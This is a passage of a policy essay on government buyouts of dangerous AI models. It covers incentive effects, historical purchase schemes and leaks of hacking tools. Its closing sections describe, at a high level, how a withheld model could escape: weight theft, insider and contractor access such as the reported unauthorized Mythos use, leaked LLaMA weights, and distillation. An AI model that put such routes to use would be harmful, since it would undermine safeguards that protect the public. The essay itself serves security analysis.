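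The type of access determines what can leak. A partner that uses a model on Anthropic's servers can lose a password but not the weights. In August Anthropic reduced the risk further by letting business customers have their code scanned by Mythos 5 (Anthropic, *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*, 2026). These customers get the model's results without using it directly, as The Next Web's *Anthropic will give defenders what its strongest model finds* (2026) points out. A dishonest customer might still submit open-source code that other people rely on, so Anthropic would need to check who is asking and why.

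The company also committed $35 million in credits to open-source security work. Maintainers can use the credits to have a model draft fixes, but not to pay volunteers for reviewing them.

### Burying a capability or buying a head start

A government that buys a capability and keeps it secret limits how many people know about it and doesn't have to choose between helping hospitals and banks. But it leaves every vulnerable system unrepaired. In the earlier example of a hacking model that would cause $1 billion of damage soon after release, a 6.3-month delay with no repairs was worth only about $25 million. If defenders fixed one in eight of the exposed systems during the delay, roughly the share of reported open-source flaws that maintainers had fixed by November, they would prevent about $125 million of damage. Each additional 1% of systems fixed would prevent another $10 million.

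The government should therefore be willing to spend much of its budget on repairs. It could pay maintainers to fix code, help hospitals install updates, and require the developer to keep giving defenders access to the model while withholding it from everyone else. If it spends the whole budget on paying the developer to withhold the model, defenders may have too few staff to use the delay.

Burying a pathogen recipe is usually better than sharing it with defenders, because few of them need to see it. With weak encryption, the government can keep the attack method secret and still tell everyone what to replace and by when, because most organisations can replace the encryption without knowing how the attack works.

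## How payment changes what developers build

When a government pays to keep a dangerous AI capability off the market, other developers learn that they can sell such capabilities and may build more of them. This is called a supply response. Dan Geer welcomed this effect in his plan to buy and publish software flaws, but a government that withholds what it buys gains nothing from a larger supply and has to buy and guard the extra capabilities.

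### A choice between two projects

Suppose an AI company has $50 million to spend on one of two projects. The safer one is a model that repairs software and is certain to earn $70 million. The more hazardous one is a model that builds working attacks. It has a 50% chance of success, and if it succeeds it will earn $120 million from firms that test their own defences. The company expects a profit of $20 million from the first and $10 million from the second, so it builds the repair model.

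The government then offers to buy any attack-building model at a price equal to the harm that withholding it would prevent. That price was $126 million for the earlier example of a model that would cause $20 million of harm a month. With the same delay, a more dangerous model that would cause $30 million of harm a month would sell for $189 million.

| Project | Income if it succeeds | Chance of success | Expected profit |
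|---|---|---|---|
| Safer model | $70 million | 100% | $20 million |
| Hazardous model, no buyout | $120 million | 50% | $10 million |
| Hazardous model, buyout at $20 million a month | $126 million | 50% | $13 million |
| Hazardous model, buyout at $30 million a month | $189 million | 50% | $44.5 million |

Only the higher price changes the company's decision. The company also has a reason to make the model as dangerous as it can, since the price rises with the harm the model could do.

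The company switches projects once the price passes $140 million. If it has already built the model, it won't sell for less than the $120 million it could get from customers. An official who knew these figures could offer $130 million, which would buy an existing model without encouraging the company to build one. But only the company knows them, and it will be tempted to exaggerate what customers would pay. The right price also varies between companies. One whose best safe project would make only $12 million would switch at $124 million, so a $130 million offer would encourage it to build the model.

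A buyout can still reduce the number of dangerous models released, even if it prompts developers to build more of them. Suppose ten companies would each release one such model if the government bought nothing, and that a buyout programme keeps 80% of models off the market. If the programme causes developers to build 40 models, eight reach the public, which is fewer than the original ten. If they build 60, 12 reach the public, and the programme has made things worse. Even with 40 models, the government would have to buy 32, at a cost of about $6 billion if each sold for $189 million.

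### Buying what the seller can't replace

The US government's best-known purchases of this kind involved leftovers from the Soviet Union. According to Kassenova's *Project Sapphire* (2022), Kazakhstan inherited almost 600 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, enough for about 20 bombs. It lay in a poorly protected warehouse at the Ulba Metallurgical Plant, which had used it to make fuel for a secret submarine project. RFE/RL's *Project Sapphire* reports that the submarine project had ended in 1981 and that Moscow had apparently forgotten about the uranium.

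Kazakhstan had decided against having nuclear weapons, and the plant that held the uranium was almost bankrupt. In 1993 its director quietly approached an American diplomat, Andy Weber, and offered to sell the uranium. American aircraft took it away in November 1994. The State Department reimbursed the plant, partly through medical aid, and Kazakhstan also received equipment for guarding nuclear material.

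Kazakhstan had no plant for enriching uranium, so it couldn't make more to sell. But the purchase did affect what Kazakh officials reported. Kassenova writes that afterwards they were ready to tell the Americans about other dangers, including spent fuel that contained tons of plutonium and unprotected samples of rare infectious diseases.

Moldova made a similar deal in 1997, after Iran had inspected Moldova's MiG-29 fighters. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Buys Moldovan Aircraft to Prevent Acquisition by Iran* reports that the United States bought 21 of them, including 14 that American officials considered capable of delivering nuclear weapons. Moldova received trucks, humanitarian aid and cash. The two governments agreed to keep the price secret, according to RFE/RL, but Moldova's finance minister soon said the cash payment was about $40 million.

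That comes to $1.9 million per aircraft, while a comparable new one cost $20 million to $25 million, so nobody would build a fighter to sell to the Pentagon at that price. But other owners might have tried to sell old ones. Former Soviet states other than Russia had 284 MiG-29s in service, and any of them could have courted Iranian buyers to get Washington to make an offer. American officials sensibly said they weren't starting a buying spree. Moldova kept six of its aircraft and planned to sell them to a country that Washington didn't object to.

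The closest equivalent in AI might be a developer going out of business. Its creditors would want to sell the model weights to the highest bidder, as Ulba's director could have done with his uranium. The government could buy the weights for much less than it would cost to train the model again, and the company would no longer have the staff or computers to make another.

### Paying for waste gas and poppies

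A purchase is riskier when the seller can produce more of what is being bought. HFC-23 is a waste gas from making the refrigerant HCFC-22. Under the Kyoto Protocol, a treaty on greenhouse gases, factories could earn credits for destroying HFC-23, which polluters elsewhere bought to emit more themselves. Carbon Brief's *Russian industry paid to increase emissions under UN carbon credits scheme* puts the gas's warming effect at 12,000 times that of carbon dioxide, so a factory could earn thousands of credits for every tonne it destroyed. Destroying the gas cost very little. According to Physics Today's *Loophole exploited in carbon-credit facilities* (2015), the credits could be worth more than it cost to make the refrigerant, the intended main product.

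According to Scientific American's *Carbon-Credits Scheme Linked to Increased Production of Greenhouse Gases*, the researchers Lambert Schneider and Anja Kollmuss found that Russian factories generated far more HFC-23 and SF6, another powerful greenhouse gas, between 2008, when the credits began, and 2013. The factories didn't make correspondingly more of their main products, so higher demand for refrigerant can't explain the change.

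An earlier study by Schneider, *Perverse incentives under the CDM*, examined a related scheme for developing countries. Factories there produced significantly less HFC-23 in periods when they couldn't claim credits for it. This is unusually good evidence that the payment increased production, because the study compares the same kind of factory with and without it.

The factories destroyed the extra gas they claimed credits for, so most of the damage came from the credits, which let polluters emit more in return for reductions that weren't real. A buyout programme would similarly waste money on extra hazardous models, and some of those models might also leak.

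Britain's attempt to buy up Afghan opium poppies in 2002 is a more famous failure, but weaker evidence. Under Operation Drown, Britain offered farmers a one-time payment of $350 per jerib (about a fifth of a hectare) of poppies destroyed. In a 2018 report, SIGAR, the US government's watchdog for Afghan reconstruction, put the cost at $30 million. Felbab-Brown (2016) writes in *Counterinsurgency, Counternarcotics, and Illicit Economies in Afghanistan* that $71.75 million was committed and that Britain abandoned the scheme in less than a year.

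SIGAR describes accusations that some farmers grew poppies to collect Britain's payments. Nobody measured how many did, and farmers had other reasons to plant. The Taliban had banned the crop in 2000, which cut cultivation from 82,000 hectares to 8,000 within a year and raised the price of opium fivefold. Farmers who had borrowed against future harvests could repay their debts only by growing more. Cultivation would probably have recovered even without the payments.

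The scheme's other problems are better documented, and some would also arise in an AI buyout. Farmers reportedly collected the opium gum before the eradication teams arrived, so they could sell the drug and also claim for the plants. An AI developer could do much the same by selling its weights and keeping a copy. Britain also had trouble checking what it was paying for. It reported that 16,500 hectares had been destroyed, which would have cost about $29 million at the promised rate. But others doubted the total, and farmers in two provinces said they were never paid. Felbab-Brown, whom SIGAR quotes, argues that local commanders pocketed much of the compensation and took bribes to leave some fields alone.

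### Paying weapons scientists

The United States and its allies also gave former Soviet weapons scientists grants for peaceful research. Russian state funding for science fell by 75% between 1991 and 1994, and Western officials feared that unpaid weapons scientists would move to countries such as Iran.

Deborah Ball and Theodore Gerber surveyed more than 600 Russian physicists, biologists and chemists at 20 institutes to see whether Western grants made them less willing to work for rogue states. According to the Wilson Center's *Will Russian Scientists Go Rogue*, 21% would consider working in Iran, Iraq, Syria or North Korea. The figure was 12% among those who had received a Western grant and 25% among the others. Scientists with Western grants were also less willing to go than those with only Russian grants. In *Russian Scientists and Rogue States* (2005), Ball and Gerber consider the Western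 programmes an overall success.

The grants may not explain the whole difference. Western funders probably chose scientists with good prospects at home, who had less reason to leave anyway. The survey asked what people would consider doing, not what they did. The State Department paid for it through one of the programmes under study. The nuclear ministry also refused to let the researchers into its institutes, where many of the scientists who mattered most worked.

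Still, there is no sign that Russia trained more weapons scientists so that they could claim the grants. Training takes years, and the grants paid for civilian work, so a young physicist didn't need to learn how to build a bomb to benefit from them. In the survey, 61% said Western money had encouraged Russian scientists to do more work with non-military uses.

A government could pay AI researchers in the same way, to work on defences when they would otherwise be developing attacks. This would cost much more per person, because the Russian scientists' salaries had collapsed, whereas leading AI companies pay their best researchers millions of dollars. Keeping researchers in the country also doesn't stop them from teaching foreign students. Parrish and Robinson (2000) write that weapons knowledge was increasingly leaving the former Soviet Union through foreigners who came to study there. In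 1998 Russia closed a course for Iranian students at a technical university in St Petersburg for this reason.

### When buying supply beats restricting demand

In *Buy Coal! A Case for Supply-Side Environmental Policy* (2012), the economist Bård Harstad makes a careful argument for paying people not to produce something. He considers a group of countries that want to limit climate change while the rest of the world does nothing. If the group burns less coal, the world price falls and other countries burn more. If it mines less coal, the price rises and other countries mine more. Most estimates he cites suggest that this leakage cancels 5% to 25% of the group's reductions.

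Harstad proposes that the group buy coal deposits in other countries and leave the coal in the ground. Suppose coal sells for $50 a tonne and each tonne does $20 of damage to the group. A foreign mine that produces coal for $48 a tonne earns only $2 a tonne in profit, so the group can offer its owner $5 a tonne and both sides gain. A mine that produces coal for $10 a tonne earns $40, which is more than the damage, so the group doesn't buy it.

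Once the group owns all the deposits that are barely worth mining, a moderate price rise no longer leads other countries to mine more, because they are already using their cheap deposits and the rest are too expensive to mine. The group can then cut its own production without causing leakage. In Harstad's model, this gives the best possible outcome for the world, even though some countries never join.

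Harstad's argument fits AI in one important way. If only American companies stop selling a dangerous capability, foreign companies can take their customers, so a buyout confined to American developers has the same weakness as a group of countries that closes only its own mines. The argument also suggests first buying models that might do great harm but earn little. A specialised model for designing pathogens might be one, and its owner should accept a low price. A general model that earns billions of dollars would be very expensive to buy, and the lost benefits to ordinary users could easily exceed the harm prevented.

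The rest of Harstad's model fits AI badly. It relies on deposits being "tangible, well defined, and possible to protect", but a developer can sell an AI model and keep a copy, which the owner of a coal mine can't do. His results also assume that the cost of mining each deposit stays fixed, so that the expensive deposits remain unprofitable after the group has bought the ones with middling costs. The cost of reaching a given level of AI capability falls quickly. A developer that can't afford to build a hacking model this year may be able to next year, and the government would have to keep buying as more developers became able to build one.

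Harstad acknowledges that a market for deposits could encourage countries to search harder for coal, since they could sell what they found to people who would never dig it up. He suggests paying them not to search, or buying areas before anyone knows what is there. In AI this would mean paying companies not to do certain research, which is difficult to define and harder to check. He also warns that owners may spend too much on reducing their costs, and that a country might take back a deposit after selling it. He suggests leasing to deal with seizure, so that the buyer pays only while the coal stays in the ground. The monthly payments proposed earlier for AI models would work the same way.

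When several countries suffer from a coal deposit's emissions, each may wait for another to buy it. A pathogen model would threaten every country, so European governments might well leave the United States to pay. Countries may also prefer being paid to helping pay. In one simple version of Harstad's model, the buying group has to compensate each outside country so generously that only two countries choose to join. He finds that many more could join if the group had to pay only the coal producers.

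### Companies that buy products to end them

Private companies also buy products to keep them off the market. In *Killer Acquisitions* (2021), the economists Colleen Cunningham, Florian Ederer and Song Ma found that when larger companies bought firms developing experimental drugs, they were less likely to continue with a drug that would have competed with one of their own. The economists estimated that 5.3% to 7.4% of the acquisitions in their sample were made to stop a competing product. These deals were especially common just below the size at which companies had to notify the US competition authorities.

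The drug company Questcor sold Acthar, a treatment for infant spasms whose price rose from $40 a vial in 2001 to more than $34,000. In 2013 it bought the American rights to Synacthen, a similar drug that was sold abroad. The Federal Trade Commission alleged that Questcor did this to prevent competition. In 2017 Questcor's new owner settled the case by agreeing to pay $100 million and license Synacthen to another company.

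Buying dangerous capabilities can also lead developers to build more of them. In *Entry for Buyout* (1988), the economist Eric Rasmusen showed that a company may enter a market where it could not otherwise profit because the established firm will pay it to leave. The established firm can discourage this by refusing to buy, but each time a new competitor appears, buying it out may cost less than competing with it. A government would be in the same position whenever a new company developed a dangerous model.

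If a drug company buys a drug along with its patent, nobody else can sell the same molecule for years, but if a government buys an AI model, another laboratory can still train one that is just as good at hacking.

### Contracts that weaken the incentive

The simplest safeguard is to buy once and announce that there will be no second purchase. That promise was believable for Kazakhstan's uranium, because there was only one warehouse of it, but less so for poppies, which farmers can plant every year. Britain called its payment a one-off and later cited this as a reason not to repeat it, but a farmer choosing what to sow in autumn 2002 could still have hoped for another.

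A government could make its promise more precise by buying only capabilities that existed before it announced the programme. Developers keep dated records of their training runs, so inspectors could usually check this. But if a company built a dangerous model a year later and the government had no other way to stop its release, officials would want to break their promise. Developers who expected this would keep building. Congress could strengthen the promise by refusing to fund purchases of capabilities developed after the cut-off date, although it could later change its mind.

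Officials could also base the price on what a capability cost to develop, regardless of the harm it could do. In the example of the two projects, the government might pay the $50 million cost plus 10%. The hazardous project has only a 50% chance of success, so a company that started it just to sell to the government would lose $22.5 million on average. Making the model more dangerous wouldn't raise the price either. The Moldovan purchase had a similar effect, because the old aircraft sold for a fraction of the cost of new ones.

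A company that could earn $120 million from customers with a successful model would refuse $55 million. Poppy farmers faced a milder version of this choice. *Afghanistan to Pay Farmers for Uprooted*, a report reposted by the Media Awareness Project, explains that Britain meant to pay farmers slightly more than they would have made from wheat. Opium was worth much more, so farmers had good reason to harvest it first. A low price therefore works best when the government can compel the sale, or when the owner has no better offer. Companies may also inflate their costs, for example by charging a whole data centre to one project. If the government promised to cover failed projects as well, it would remove the risk that discourages companies from trying.

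A third possibility is to ban the seller from rebuilding what it sold and to reclaim the money if it does. This would have helped in Afghanistan, where a farmer could accept the payment and plant again. For AI, a ban on training another model with the same hacking skill would soon become a ban on most progress, because the company's next general model would probably have that skill anyway. A better contract would forbid the company from building a product for attackers and from releasing any model with the skill without agreed safeguards.

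The company's employees could still leave and start again elsewhere. California, where many AI companies are based, generally refuses to enforce contracts that stop employees from working for a competitor, but it allows such terms for people who sell their share of a business. A buyout could therefore bind the founders of a small company more easily than the engineers of a large one. The government could also refuse to buy from any firm founded by people it had already paid, though the founders might hide their involvement.

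The fourth safeguard is to pay developers for reporting a capability, not for the capability itself. Suppose the government offers $2 million to any developer that reports a dangerous capability before release and helps officials test it. Nobody would spend $50 million on a hazardous project to collect that reward. But a developer that found the capability by accident would have some reason to come forward, especially if the law also protected it from punishment for what it reported. The reward should be the same for every serious report, or developers would again gain by making their models more dangerous.

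Rewards are less safe when findings are cheap to produce. A researcher with an open-weight model can build some browser exploits for about $1,000 each, so even a small reward could attract thousands of reports. Those reports are useful if they describe software flaws that someone will fix. Offering the same reward for pathogen recipes would be reckless, because people would start asking models to produce them. The government could instead pay for evidence that a model's safeguards fail, and forbid researchers to generate a complete recipe.

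### When danger is a by-product

A buyout may affect the largest AI companies less than described above. They train general models to write software, and a model that can repair code can usually attack it too, as the Fable jailbreak suggested. If a company will earn billions of dollars from a model anyway, a $189 million buyout is unlikely to affect whether it trains the model. Payment might therefore change what the company reports much more than what it builds.

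But HFC-23 was a by-product too, and factories made more of it when they were paid for it. They could adjust how much waste they created without changing how much refrigerant they sold. AI developers can similarly give a general model extra practice at hacking, or spend more on discovering how dangerous it can be. They can also do less to remove a danger. For example, a company that would normally leave certain virology papers out of its training data might keep them if it could be paid for the resulting skill.

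A large company would take some risk in deliberately building dangerous capabilities to sell to the government, since its employees could expose it and it depends on the government's goodwill. The temptation is greater for a small firm that specialises in hacking or biology, because a buyout could be worth more than all its other income. Independent finders are the most likely to respond to payment, since they can choose a new target every week. A programme limited to a few large developers would therefore encourage the least new supply, though those developers mostly cooperated in 2026 without payment.

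### Threats to release

If buyouts are possible, a developer could also threaten to publish its model's weights unless the government pays. Without a new law forbidding the release, this could be hard to tell apart from ordinary bargaining. Moldova's warning to American officials that Iran wanted its aircraft was helpful, but it was also a good way to start a negotiation.

A developer's threat to publish a model is credible if it would still publish after the government refused to pay. A company that makes its money by selling access to a secret model would lose by publishing it, so its threat is probably empty. A company that regularly publishes its models would gain users and attention, so its threat is more credible. That company might need only $5 million to make up for not publishing, but if the government would pay up to $126 million to prevent the release, the company can demand far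 more.

Paying may not keep a capability off the market, because the developer can keep a copy. In 2024 the American health-payments company Change Healthcare paid hackers about $22 million after they stole patient data. A second group soon said it had the data and demanded more money. An established AI company would be easier to sue than a criminal gang, but someone who discovers a capability and sells it anonymously might not be.

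Governments can discourage threats by refusing to pay, as many do with kidnappers, but some people will then carry out their threats. In 2007 Ecuador offered to leave the oil under part of Yasuní National Park in the ground if other countries paid it $3.6 billion, about half of what it expected to earn from drilling. Mongabay's *Want to stop climate change?* (2012) reports that Harstad saw such projects as the best and perhaps ideal way to reduce emissions. Other countries had paid only about $13 million by 2013, when Ecuador abandoned the plan, and drilling began three years later. The oil was Ecuador's own and it had real costs to cover, so its offer wasn't extortion, but the buyers faced the same choice between paying and letting the drilling happen.

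A law that let the government block dangerous releases would weaken most domestic developers' threats to release a model unless they were paid. A developer that couldn't legally publish its model could sell only its cooperation. Officials could pay its reasonable costs through a fixed procedure, without bargaining over how much damage the model could do. The law wouldn't reach foreign companies or unidentified finders. If one of them made a credible threat, the government might do better to spend the money on warning defenders and repairing systems, which would help even if the seller had kept a copy.

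## How government stockpiles leak

A government that buys dangerous capabilities must store them, and each addition gives thieves more reason to break in. American agencies and their contractors have lost control of hacking tools several times since 2016. Criminals and foreign spies later used some of those tools to disrupt hospitals and steal money.

### The Shadow Brokers and EternalBlue

In August 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing hacking tools from the Equation Group, the name security companies use for the NSA's hackers. It offered the rest to the highest bidder, released more over the following months, and published a large final batch in April 2017. According to Symantec's *Buckeye*, that batch included EternalBlue, an exploit for a Windows flaw. The NSA had known about the flaw for several years without telling Microsoft.

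Fortune (2017) reported in May that nobody knew who the Shadow Brokers were. The public still doesn't know who they are or how they got into the NSA's files. The agency warned Microsoft after learning of the theft, and Microsoft released a fix in March 2017, a month before EternalBlue appeared online. But Goodin reports in *Fearing Shadow Brokers Leak NSA Reported Critical Flaw To Microsoft* that NSA officials failed to tell anyone else how serious the flaw was.

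On 12 May 2017 attackers used EternalBlue in WannaCry, a program that locked computers and demanded a ransom. It spread to at least 150 countries. Britain's National Audit Office found that it affected at least 81 of England's 236 health trusts. NHS England, which oversees those trusts, estimated that more than 19,000 appointments were cancelled. The health service had sent urgent alerts about the fix in March and April, but every infected organisation was running an unpatched or unsupported version of Windows.

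NotPetya followed six weeks later and also used leaked NSA tools, according to Axios' *China-linked group used NSA hacking tools before they leaked* (2019). US prosecutors later charged Russian military intelligence officers with the attack. The Justice Department's *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged* puts the losses of just three victims at nearly $1 billion. One of them, a Pennsylvania hospital group, lost its most important computer systems for about a week. CyberScoop's *US charges Russian GRU officers for NotPetya, other major hacks* cites estimates of the worldwide cost as high as $10 billion, about 400 times the $25.1 million the NSA set aside for buying vulnerabilities in 2013. NotPetya also had other ways to spread, so the leak wasn't to blame for all of the damage.

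### Tools that leak when agencies use them

At least one other group had some of the NSA's tools before the Shadow Brokers published anything. Symantec found that Buckeye, a hacking group linked to China, used a variant of an NSA tool against targets in Hong Kong and Belgium in March 2016. The variant differed from the version that leaked later. Symantec thinks Buckeye may have captured network traffic during an NSA attack and rebuilt the tool from that. It considers it less likely that Buckeye got the tool from a badly secured NSA server or a disloyal insider.

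A Symantec director told CBS News that Buckeye's hackers used the tools for two years without anyone noticing. Check Point Research later reported strong evidence that a second Chinese group, APT31, had obtained Equation Group files, which it couldn't have pieced together from traffic alone.

An agency therefore risks giving an exploit away each time it attacks a capable target. An agency that buys a flaw and never uses it avoids this risk. The risk is smaller for an AI model, because a victim who records an attack may recover the exploit the model wrote but not the model's weights.

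### The CIA's Vault 7 files

The CIA's worst loss came from one of its own software engineers, Joshua Schulte. He abused his administrator privileges and sent files to WikiLeaks in 2016, according to Nextgov's *Ex-CIA officer and WikiLeaks source sentenced to 40 years* (2024). WikiLeaks published them the next year as Vault 7. The files described how the CIA hacked Apple and Android phones and tried to turn internet-connected televisions into listening devices.

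A judge sentenced Schulte to 40 years in February 2024, for the theft and for possessing images of child sexual abuse. "We will likely never know the full extent of the damage," the judge said, though he had no doubt it was massive (Fortune, 2024). Once the files were published, targets knew what to look for and software makers knew which of their products the CIA could break into. The makers could then start fixing them, which they couldn't have done if Schulte had secretly sold the files to one foreign government.

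The CIA learned of Schulte's theft only when WikiLeaks announced it about a year later, according to an internal review, part of which Senator Ron Wyden released in 2020. Without that announcement, the agency might never have found out. The reviewers estimated that Schulte took between 180 gigabytes and 34 terabytes, a range so wide that the CIA evidently couldn't tell what was missing.

### The Trenchant executive who sold to Russia

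Peter Williams was general manager of Trenchant, a division of the defence contractor L3Harris that builds hacking tools for the US government and a few allies. Over three years he stole eight exploit components and sold them to a Russian broker. CyberScoop reported that details read out in court pointed to Operation Zero as the broker, which advertised $20 million for a full phone exploit in 2023.

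Williams pleaded guilty on 29 October 2025, and on 24 February 2026 a judge sentenced him to 87 months in prison. The Justice Department's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months* says that he sold the components for up to $4 million in cryptocurrency and that the theft cost his employer $35 million. The US Attorney said the tools would have given Russia access to millions of devices. The government hasn't said whether anyone used the tools, or against whom.

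Williams signed contracts with the broker, which paid him for each component and made further payments for support. The terms were much like those an honest seller would get from an American agency. Trenchant had promised its customers exclusivity and may well have meant it, but the promise depended on every employee with access keeping it, including Williams, who was in charge.

Background checks probably wouldn't have caught Williams. He had worked for Australia's signals intelligence agency from around 2007 until the mid-2010s (Uren, 2025, *Peter Williams, Ex-ASD, Pleads Guilty to Selling Eight Exploits to Russia*), so he had presumably passed stricter checks than most employees of AI companies face.

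### Where Coruna came from

Coruna is a kit of 23 exploits that can break into iPhones running software released between September 2019 and December 2023. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Coruna* (2026) reports that three different actors used it in 2025. In February, a customer of a surveillance company used parts of it against carefully chosen targets. In the summer, a suspected Russian espionage group planted the same code on Ukrainian websites. By the end of the year, criminals operating from China had put the whole kit on fake financial websites to steal cryptocurrency from visitors with vulnerable phones.

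Some evidence suggests that the kit began as an American government tool, but none of it is conclusive. Its developers wrote their notes in native-level English. Rocky Cole, a co-founder of the phone security company iVerify, called an American origin "a good bet, though certainly not a sure bet", according to Nextgov's *Potential US-built hacking tools obtained by foreign spies and cybercriminals, research says* (2026). The Russian security company Kaspersky (2026) is confident that whoever wrote Coruna's deepest exploits also wrote those used in Operation Triangulation, a 2023 campaign that Russian officials blamed on the NSA.

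The most specific claim comes from Franceschi-Bicchierai (2026), in *L3Harris faces scrutiny over lapses in downstream due diligence*. Two former L3Harris employees told him that Trenchant had built at least part of Coruna. Both knew the company's iPhone tools but spoke anonymously, and L3Harris didn't respond to his request for comment. Schneier (2026), in *Possible US Government iPhone Hacking Tool Leaked*, treats this as settling the question, although the original headline said only "likely".

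Google says it is unclear how the Coruna kit spread. Williams may have sold it to the Russians, and the timing fits, since a suspected Russian group had it by mid-2025. But a surveillance company's customer had parts of it before that. Google suspects an active market in second-hand exploits, in which buyers pass on tools they have finished with.

The damage has continued long after the flaws were fixed. In January 2024 Apple fixed one of the main flaws that Coruna uses, more than a year before Google first saw anyone exploit it. In November 2026 criminals were still using Coruna and a similar kit, DarkSword, against phones that people hadn't updated. *An Instagram ad was all it took* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a DarkSword attack that began when an advertisement loaded as the user scrolled. *MoldyRoost* (Roshan and Stein, 2026) links more than 480 advertising domains to a single operation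 that used both kits and targeted people in over 47 countries.

### Why nobody can calculate a leak rate

The formula for how long a secret lasts depends on the probability that a stockpile leaks in a given year. We can't calculate that probability from these cases without also knowing how many stockpiles existed and how many leaks went unnoticed.

Three of the losses are certainly American in origin: the NSA's tools, Vault 7 and the Trenchant components. They happened over about ten years. If agencies and contractors held ten comparable collections throughout that time, the annual loss rate was 3%. If they held 100, it was 0.3%. If two more losses went undiscovered for each known one, those rates rise to 9% and 0.9%. That is a thirtyfold range, and nobody outside the government can narrow it. Officials can't remove all the uncertainty either, because a foreign service that steals a tool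 has every reason to hide the theft.

The cases are better evidence about how leaks happen. Investigators have publicly established the route for only two of them, and in both the thief was an employee whose job gave him access. Both men took many tools, and neither employer stopped the theft in progress.

How a government divides up what it holds therefore matters. Suppose it has ten capabilities and each vault has a 2% chance of a break-in each year. If it keeps everything in one vault, it has a 2% chance of losing all ten. If it uses ten separate vaults, it has an 18% chance of losing at least one, but less than one chance in a thousand of losing three or more. The average number lost is the same either way. Ten losses at once are probably worse than ten spread over many years, because defenders would have to repair everything together. A single vault is cheaper to guard well, but it is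 also a more attractive target. A reasonable compromise is one secure building in which no employee can reach more than a small part of the collection.

### How a withheld AI model could escape

Thieves could copy the weights. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 RAND report by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, identifies 38 routes of attack and defines five security levels by the kind of attacker each should stop. It has become the standard reference for discussing this risk.

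| Security level | Attackers it should stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professional criminals trying their luck |
| 3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders |
| 4 | Routine operations by the most capable states |
| 5 | Those states' highest-priority operations |

Foreign spies would obviously prioritise a model that a government had paid to keep off the market, so it would need level 5 security. No leading company appears to have reached that level yet. In May 2026 the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* set out a first version of the level's requirements for data centres, and the think tank IFP has called for a national "sprint" to reach it. In *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker points out that companies don't say publicly which level they have reached. The speaker also says that developers sometimes still kept weights on researchers' own machines,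 including laptops, although they were increasingly confining them to data centres.

The government doesn't publish a rating for its own facilities either. The NSA and the CIA guard their secrets against the attackers that level 5 describes, but both have lost hacking tools.

Employees can leak a company's methods as well as its weights. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) applies the same approach to methods and lists 44 routes of attack. A company can gather its weights in one place and guard them, but its methods are scattered across code, documents, messages and people's memories, and an employee can give some of them away in a short conversation.

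People with permission to use a model can also pass it on. In 2023 Meta shared the weights of its LLaMA model with approved researchers, and within about a week someone had posted them online for anyone to download.

#### The reported access to Mythos

In a less serious case, according to a Bloomberg story summarised by Fortune (2026), a small group of outsiders began using Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, partly through one member's job at an Anthropic contractor. The group guessed where the model was hosted from knowledge of Anthropic's past practices, which hackers had obtained in a breach at Mercor, an AI training start-up. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model* dates the first access to the day Anthropic announced Project Glasswing.

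*Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic’s Mythos AI* (Jungco, 2026) quotes Anthropic as saying it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a vendor's systems. The company said it had found no evidence of any effect on its core systems, and it didn't confirm that anyone had got in. Bloomberg reported that the group hadn't used Mythos for cyberattacks but had used it continuously and still had access about two weeks later.

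If the report is right, the weights never left Anthropic's control, and the company could end the access by closing an account. That is an advantage of keeping a model on the developer's servers. But the group apparently got in through a contractor on the first day, even though Anthropic had chosen its partners carefully. An agency that bought exclusive access to a model would face the same danger if it let its own contractors use it.

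#### Copying a model through its answers

A competitor can also copy part of a model's ability without access to its weights. It sends the model many questions, collects the answers and trains its own model on them. Developers use this method, called distillation, legitimately to make smaller versions of their own models. In April 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google began sharing information to detect Chinese competitors who distill their models without permission, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026).

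Nobody can distill a model that has no users, but the risk grows as more defenders get access, and a dishonest partner's questions may look much like ordinary work. Anthropic's scanning service for business customers limits this risk because they see a list of flaws, not the reasoning that a copier would want to train on.

### Should the state or the developer hold the weights?

If a government buys a copy of a model and the developer keeps its own, thieves have two targets. Suppose a developer has a 10% chance of losing the weights in a year and a government vault has a 2% chance. The chance that at least one copy leaks is then 11.8%, so the purchase makes theft slightly more likely, however good the vault is. If the developer deletes its copy, the chance falls to 2%. Nearly all the benefit of state custody therefore comes from the deletion, which the government can't fully verify.

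The 2% figure is based on the assumption that the state guards secrets better than companies do, and there are good reasons to think it can. Agencies can keep a model on a network with no connection to the internet. They can search people at the door, require security clearances and threaten long prison sentences. A company that sells access to millions of customers has to connect its servers to the outside world and would struggle to hire researchers under such rules. It may also want to move fast, and security slows work. Companies look no better than agencies in the public record, but thefts from a company may be even less likely to become public than thefts from the CIA.

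Model weights may be harder to steal than exploits because the files are so large. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte, while an exploit may fit in an email, so a guard or network monitor is more likely to notice the theft of a model. But size is no protection if nobody is watching. The CIA's reviewers thought Schulte might have taken as much as 34 terabytes. A thief also needs expensive computers to run a large model, which rules out most criminals but not a rival state.

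State custody makes the least sense for a hacking model that defenders need. A classified facility would be poorly suited to serving hospitals and volunteer programmers, and if the developer keeps a copy to serve them, the government's copy only adds risk. The government would do better to leave the weights with the developer and pay to bring the developer's security closer to level 5. It could make the payments conditional on inspections.

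Few people need access to a model that designs pathogens, so the government could hold the only copy. It could also pay the developer to destroy the model, without keeping a copy for itself. A thief would then have nothing to steal from the government, but vaccine researchers could no longer use the model to work out what an attacker might make.

The developer may hold a dangerous collection of software flaws, whatever happens to the model's weights. A thief who stole Anthropic's list of flaws that open-source maintainers haven't yet fixed would need the model less.

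### Limiting the damage

The simplest precaution is to make fewer copies. If each copy has a 2% chance of leaking in a year, there is almost a 10% chance that at least one of five will leak. Losing the only copy of a capability that the government bought to keep out of use would do little harm, so it doesn't need the backups that are sensible for most government data. Agencies like to have their own copies, so a buyout contract could state how many may exist, who holds each one and who has to approve another.

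Deleting exploits is worth considering from the start. Once an agency has bought a software flaw and the maker has fixed it, the agency has no defensive reason to keep the exploit, which can still hurt everyone who hasn't updated. Criminals have used Coruna against people who hadn't updated. The agency may want to keep attacking unpatched foreign machines, but then it should have to argue for that openly within the government.

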